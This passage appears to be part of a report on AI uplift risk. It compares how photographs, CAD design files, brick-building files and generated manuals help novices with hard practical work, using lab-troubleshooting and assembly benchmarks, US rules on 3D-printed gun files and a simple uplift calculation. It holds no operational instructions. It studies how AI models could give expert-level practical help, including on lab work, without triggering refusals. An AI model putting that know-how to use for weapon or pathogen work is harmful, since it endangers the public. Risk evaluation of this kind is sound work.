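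Experts averaged 42, 48 and 64 percent on the three sets of tasks. Until shortly before the report, AI models gave much worse advice based on images than a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory would. In mid-2025 the institute saw models beat the experts at this for the first time, a year after models had passed experts on its text-only troubleshooting questions.

The institute also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. This suggests that feedback helps, but it doesn't show that the extra use caused the success, because more capable or more determined people may have asked more questions. The finding also covers all use of the model, so it doesn't show how much the photographs contributed.

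Active Site ran its larger trial in the same summer that models first beat experts on the institute's image questions, but the trial was a poor test of visual feedback because many participants never uploaded an image. A better test would give every novice the same chatbot and let only half of them send photographs.

For now, photographs given to a model seem to help more with difficult practical work than images it generates. Models outperform experts at advising from photographs, and their advice addresses mistakes that no set of instructions can anticipate. The evidence for generated images is weaker, and the best of it is one expert's view that a limited number might help a novice.

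Photographs are also hard to guard against. A request for help with a failed experiment usually comes from someone doing legitimate work, and the image may not show what the experiment is for. GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions in SecureBio's test. That is reasonable, since the test contains no openly hazardous material, but it shows that a model can give expert-level help with practical problems without being asked anything it would refuse.

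### Design files and automatic checks

Unlike a picture, a CAD model of the lamp's hinge stores its exact shape, so software can measure it, test whether the two halves collide, and prepare it for a 3D printer. It also lets the builder fix a tight pin by changing one number to make the hole 0.2 mm wider.

For a novice, the automatic checks may matter more than the precision, because software can throw out some of the bad versions that a novice wouldn't recognise. A lamp with 12 parts has 66 pairs of parts that might overlap, and a computer can check them all without any information about lamps. These checks can't find every fault, so a lamp that falls over whenever someone extends the arm could still pass them all.

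AI models can recover most of the shape of a simple part from three good drawings, but objects with several parts are harder. *ASSEMCAD* (Dong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 120 mechanical assemblies. Each model had to write code that builds the assembly in CAD software from a written description, with or without a picture. The researchers counted how often the code ran. They also had a language model read the code and judge whether it preserved the intended structure, such as which parts connect to which. The table converts their percentages into numbers of assemblies.

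| System | Text: code ran | Text: kept the structure | Text and picture: code ran | Text and picture: kept the structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 102 | 1 | 79 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95 | 80 | 95 | 77 |
| AssemCAD | 107 | 105 | 101 | 99 |

Claude's code ran for 102 of the 120 assemblies but preserved the structure of only one. A file that opens without an error can therefore be as misleading as a tidy diagram with a misplaced label. Adding a picture to the description didn't help any of these systems preserve the structure, perhaps because a picture of the outside shows little about how the parts connect.

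Claude's score of one probably makes its designs look worse than they were. When an AI judge rated the structure of the finished assemblies from images, Claude averaged 2.70, not far below the 2.88 of Qwen3.7-Max, whose code kept the structure of 47 assemblies. Claude may have put many parts in roughly the right places without recording how they join. That would still be a serious defect in a design file, because when one part was moved, the others would not move with it.

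AssemCAD, the researchers' own system, has a language model plan the connections between parts before producing any shapes. The plan lists the parts, the places where each can connect, such as a hole or a shaft, and the type of joint between them. The model must also justify each joint with a rule from a list of 62 engineering principles. Ordinary software then builds the parts, checks that each planned hole exists, calculates each part's position and checks for collisions. It allows intended overlaps, such as the teeth of meshing gears. If a check fails, the language model receives the error report and tries again.

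Part of AssemCAD's advantage comes from the test, because the scoring favors the explicit connections that AssemCAD is designed to produce. Dong and colleagues call its output "production-ready", by which they mean that the code runs, the parts connect properly and no parts collide unintentionally. They exclude materials, manufacturing methods and tolerance analysis. A build specification needs all three, so even a successful AssemCAD file is incomplete as one.

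### Toy bricks

Toy bricks avoid much of that work, because a factory has already chosen the material and made every piece to a close tolerance. The designer only has to decide which bricks to use and where they go. In *Prompt-to-Parts* (Noever, 2025), a language model designed brick structures using a software library of available parts and permitted moves. It produced a text file listing each brick's type, position and rotation in building order, which other programs can turn into an illustrated manual.

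A one-line request for a large, detailed International Space Station produced a model with 3,122 parts and a 112-page manual. A castle had 860 parts and 83 steps. An image generator could not be expected to keep track of thousands of bricks across a hundred separate pictures. The brick file makes this easy because every page shows the same stored model with a few more pieces added.

The system can't check whether a model would hold together. Noever warns that some bricks may float with no connection to the rest, or occupy the same space as others. Parts can also have the wrong shape for their job, such as a screwdriver with a blunt rectangular tip. A manual could be consistent for 112 pages and still include a step that places a brick where it connects to nothing.

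Other software can catch some of these faults. Noever cites an earlier brick generator that accounted for physics and produced stable designs 98.8 percent of the time, although it used fewer kinds of bricks and didn't plan the order of assembly.

### Making the manual from the design

Exact designs also make better instructional images possible. *AssemblyBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) produced manuals for 2,789 furniture items, appliances and machine assemblies, starting with a finished CAD model of each object. A physics program tried to pull the object apart one piece at a time. Reversing a successful sequence gave the assembly order and the path each part had to follow. Graphics software then made a line drawing of each step from a fixed viewpoint, and GPT-4.1 named the parts and wrote the captions.

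These drawings show the lamp's spring on the wrong side of the hinge only if the design has it there. The method avoids two of the image generators' main weaknesses, spatial reasoning and consistency between panels, because ordinary software handles both. The captions can still be wrong, because a language model writes them from the drawings.

A correct manual didn't make assembly easy for a machine. Li and colleagues trained a model to read the manuals and move the parts into place in a physics simulation without gravity. It completed 13.57 percent of the test objects with the captions and 15 percent without them, which suggests that it got most of its information from the drawings. When the researchers told it which part went with each step, it completed 33.57 percent, so matching the drawn parts to the real ones was a major obstacle. People would probably do much better, but they too can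 pick up the wrong bracket when several look alike.

A design file can also hold information that a drawing of the shape would not show. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (D'Souza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each part's name, quantity and material, along with how tightly to turn the bolts. An ordinary sorting procedure works out the order of assembly from stored rules about which parts must come before others. For each step, a language model receives only the relevant facts and must state them in one sentence without adding any. The system won't export the manual until a person has dealt with every warning.

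A trial run on a six-part motor assembly took about half a minute and produced a correct instruction to fit four bolts and tighten them to 2.5 newton metres. An image generator asked to illustrate the same assembly might print a believable number that nobody had specified. The trial run also produced an unnecessary electrical warning for a metal bracket, because the bracket's name contained the word "motor".

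This is weak evidence that the system works in general, because the team used a built-in example instead of reading a new CAD file, and the system can't yet check whether a part could physically move into position. Both this method and AssemblyBench's need a finished design to start from. Someone who has an exact design can easily make accurate pictures of it, but the pictures add little risk beyond that of the design itself. Someone who has only an idea, or a photograph of the outside, can't get the same accuracy from these methods.

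### How US law treats files for printed guns

Regulators have dealt with the difference between a design file and a picture in their policy on 3D-printed guns. In 2013, a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for a printable gun. The State Department ordered it to take them down while officials considered whether posting them broke export law. By then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times. The group sued, and in 2018 the department agreed to a settlement that would have allowed publication. Several states objected, and a federal judge blocked it.

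In 2020, the government moved many firearms from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's. Commerce doesn't normally control published information, but it made an exception for certain gun files on the internet that are ready to go into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. The exception took effect in 2021, after more litigation. The general definitions of controlled information also cover pictures, but this exception applies only to files that a machine can use directly. A diagram of the same part in a published book would normally be outside these rules.

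A 2018 New Jersey law makes a similar distinction. It bans giving anyone except a licensed or registered manufacturer digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed has challenged such restrictions as limits on free speech. That argument is harder to dismiss for a drawing, which people read, than for a file that mainly controls a machine.

In early 2026, lawmakers in New York, California and Washington state also proposed requiring 3D printers to detect and block files for gun parts. Targeting printers makes sense because anyone can copy a file, but a state can regulate a printer's manufacturer. The proposals rely on the file containing an exact shape that software can inspect. False alarms are a serious problem because many harmless brackets and tubes resemble gun parts. No comparable check exists for a printed diagram, since a person has to make the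 object from it.

These laws reflect a judgment that files carry more risk, but they don't measure how much more. Someone with a file still needs a suitable printer and material, and has to finish and assemble the parts. An AI's untested design may also add very little if a person can download one that others have already built and tested.

### One assistant for every stage

The same assistant increasingly handles pictures, photographs and design files, whereas comparing them one by one assumes that people use them separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can analyse scientific data, plot the results, build a website and check that the site works. SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.6 on several CAD benchmarks as well as the VCT. A beginner could ask such an assistant to write the lamp's parts list, draw the arm and produce a file for the hinge. If a photograph then showed the hinge jamming,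 the assistant could change the file and the beginner could print it again.

Rating image output alone may therefore understate what the whole assistant can do. Suppose the beginner faces three obstacles: understanding the design, making accurate parts and finding faults. With text alone, they have a 50 percent chance of getting past each one. A picture raises the first chance to 90 percent, a design file the second and photographic feedback the third. The chances of a working lamp with text alone, with one of these additions and with all three are

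$$0.5^3 = 0.125 \qquad\qquad 0.9 \times 0.5^2 = 0.225 \qquad\qquad 0.9^3 \approx 0.73$$

Each addition, tested separately, would raise the success rate by 10 percentage points. Adding those gains together would predict a rate of 42.5 percent, but the beginner would reach 73 percent with the full set. The picture also adds more in combination than alone, since removing it from the full set would lower the rate by more than 30 points, to about 40 percent.

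The calculation assumes that the three additions solve different problems, but in practice they may overlap. If the beginner can send a photograph whenever something looks wrong, misunderstanding the design at the start may matter little, and removing the picture might make almost no difference. The assistant also may not need an image generator for its diagrams, since it can draw them with code or have software draw a part from its design file.

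Combining the stages can also spread mistakes. If the assistant is wrong about how the spring works, the parts list, diagram and file may all contain the same error, and their agreement will make the design look more trustworthy than it is. A photograph of the sagging arm is more likely to expose the error than another diagram, because it adds information that didn't come from the assistant.

The objection is a good reason to test complete assistants. OpenAI has assessed its image models and language models separately, which could miss help that they provide only when used together. A trial could give one group of novices the full assistant and another the same assistant with image generation switched off. The first group's success rate would help show how much risk the product poses, and the difference between the groups would show how much of that risk comes from image generation.
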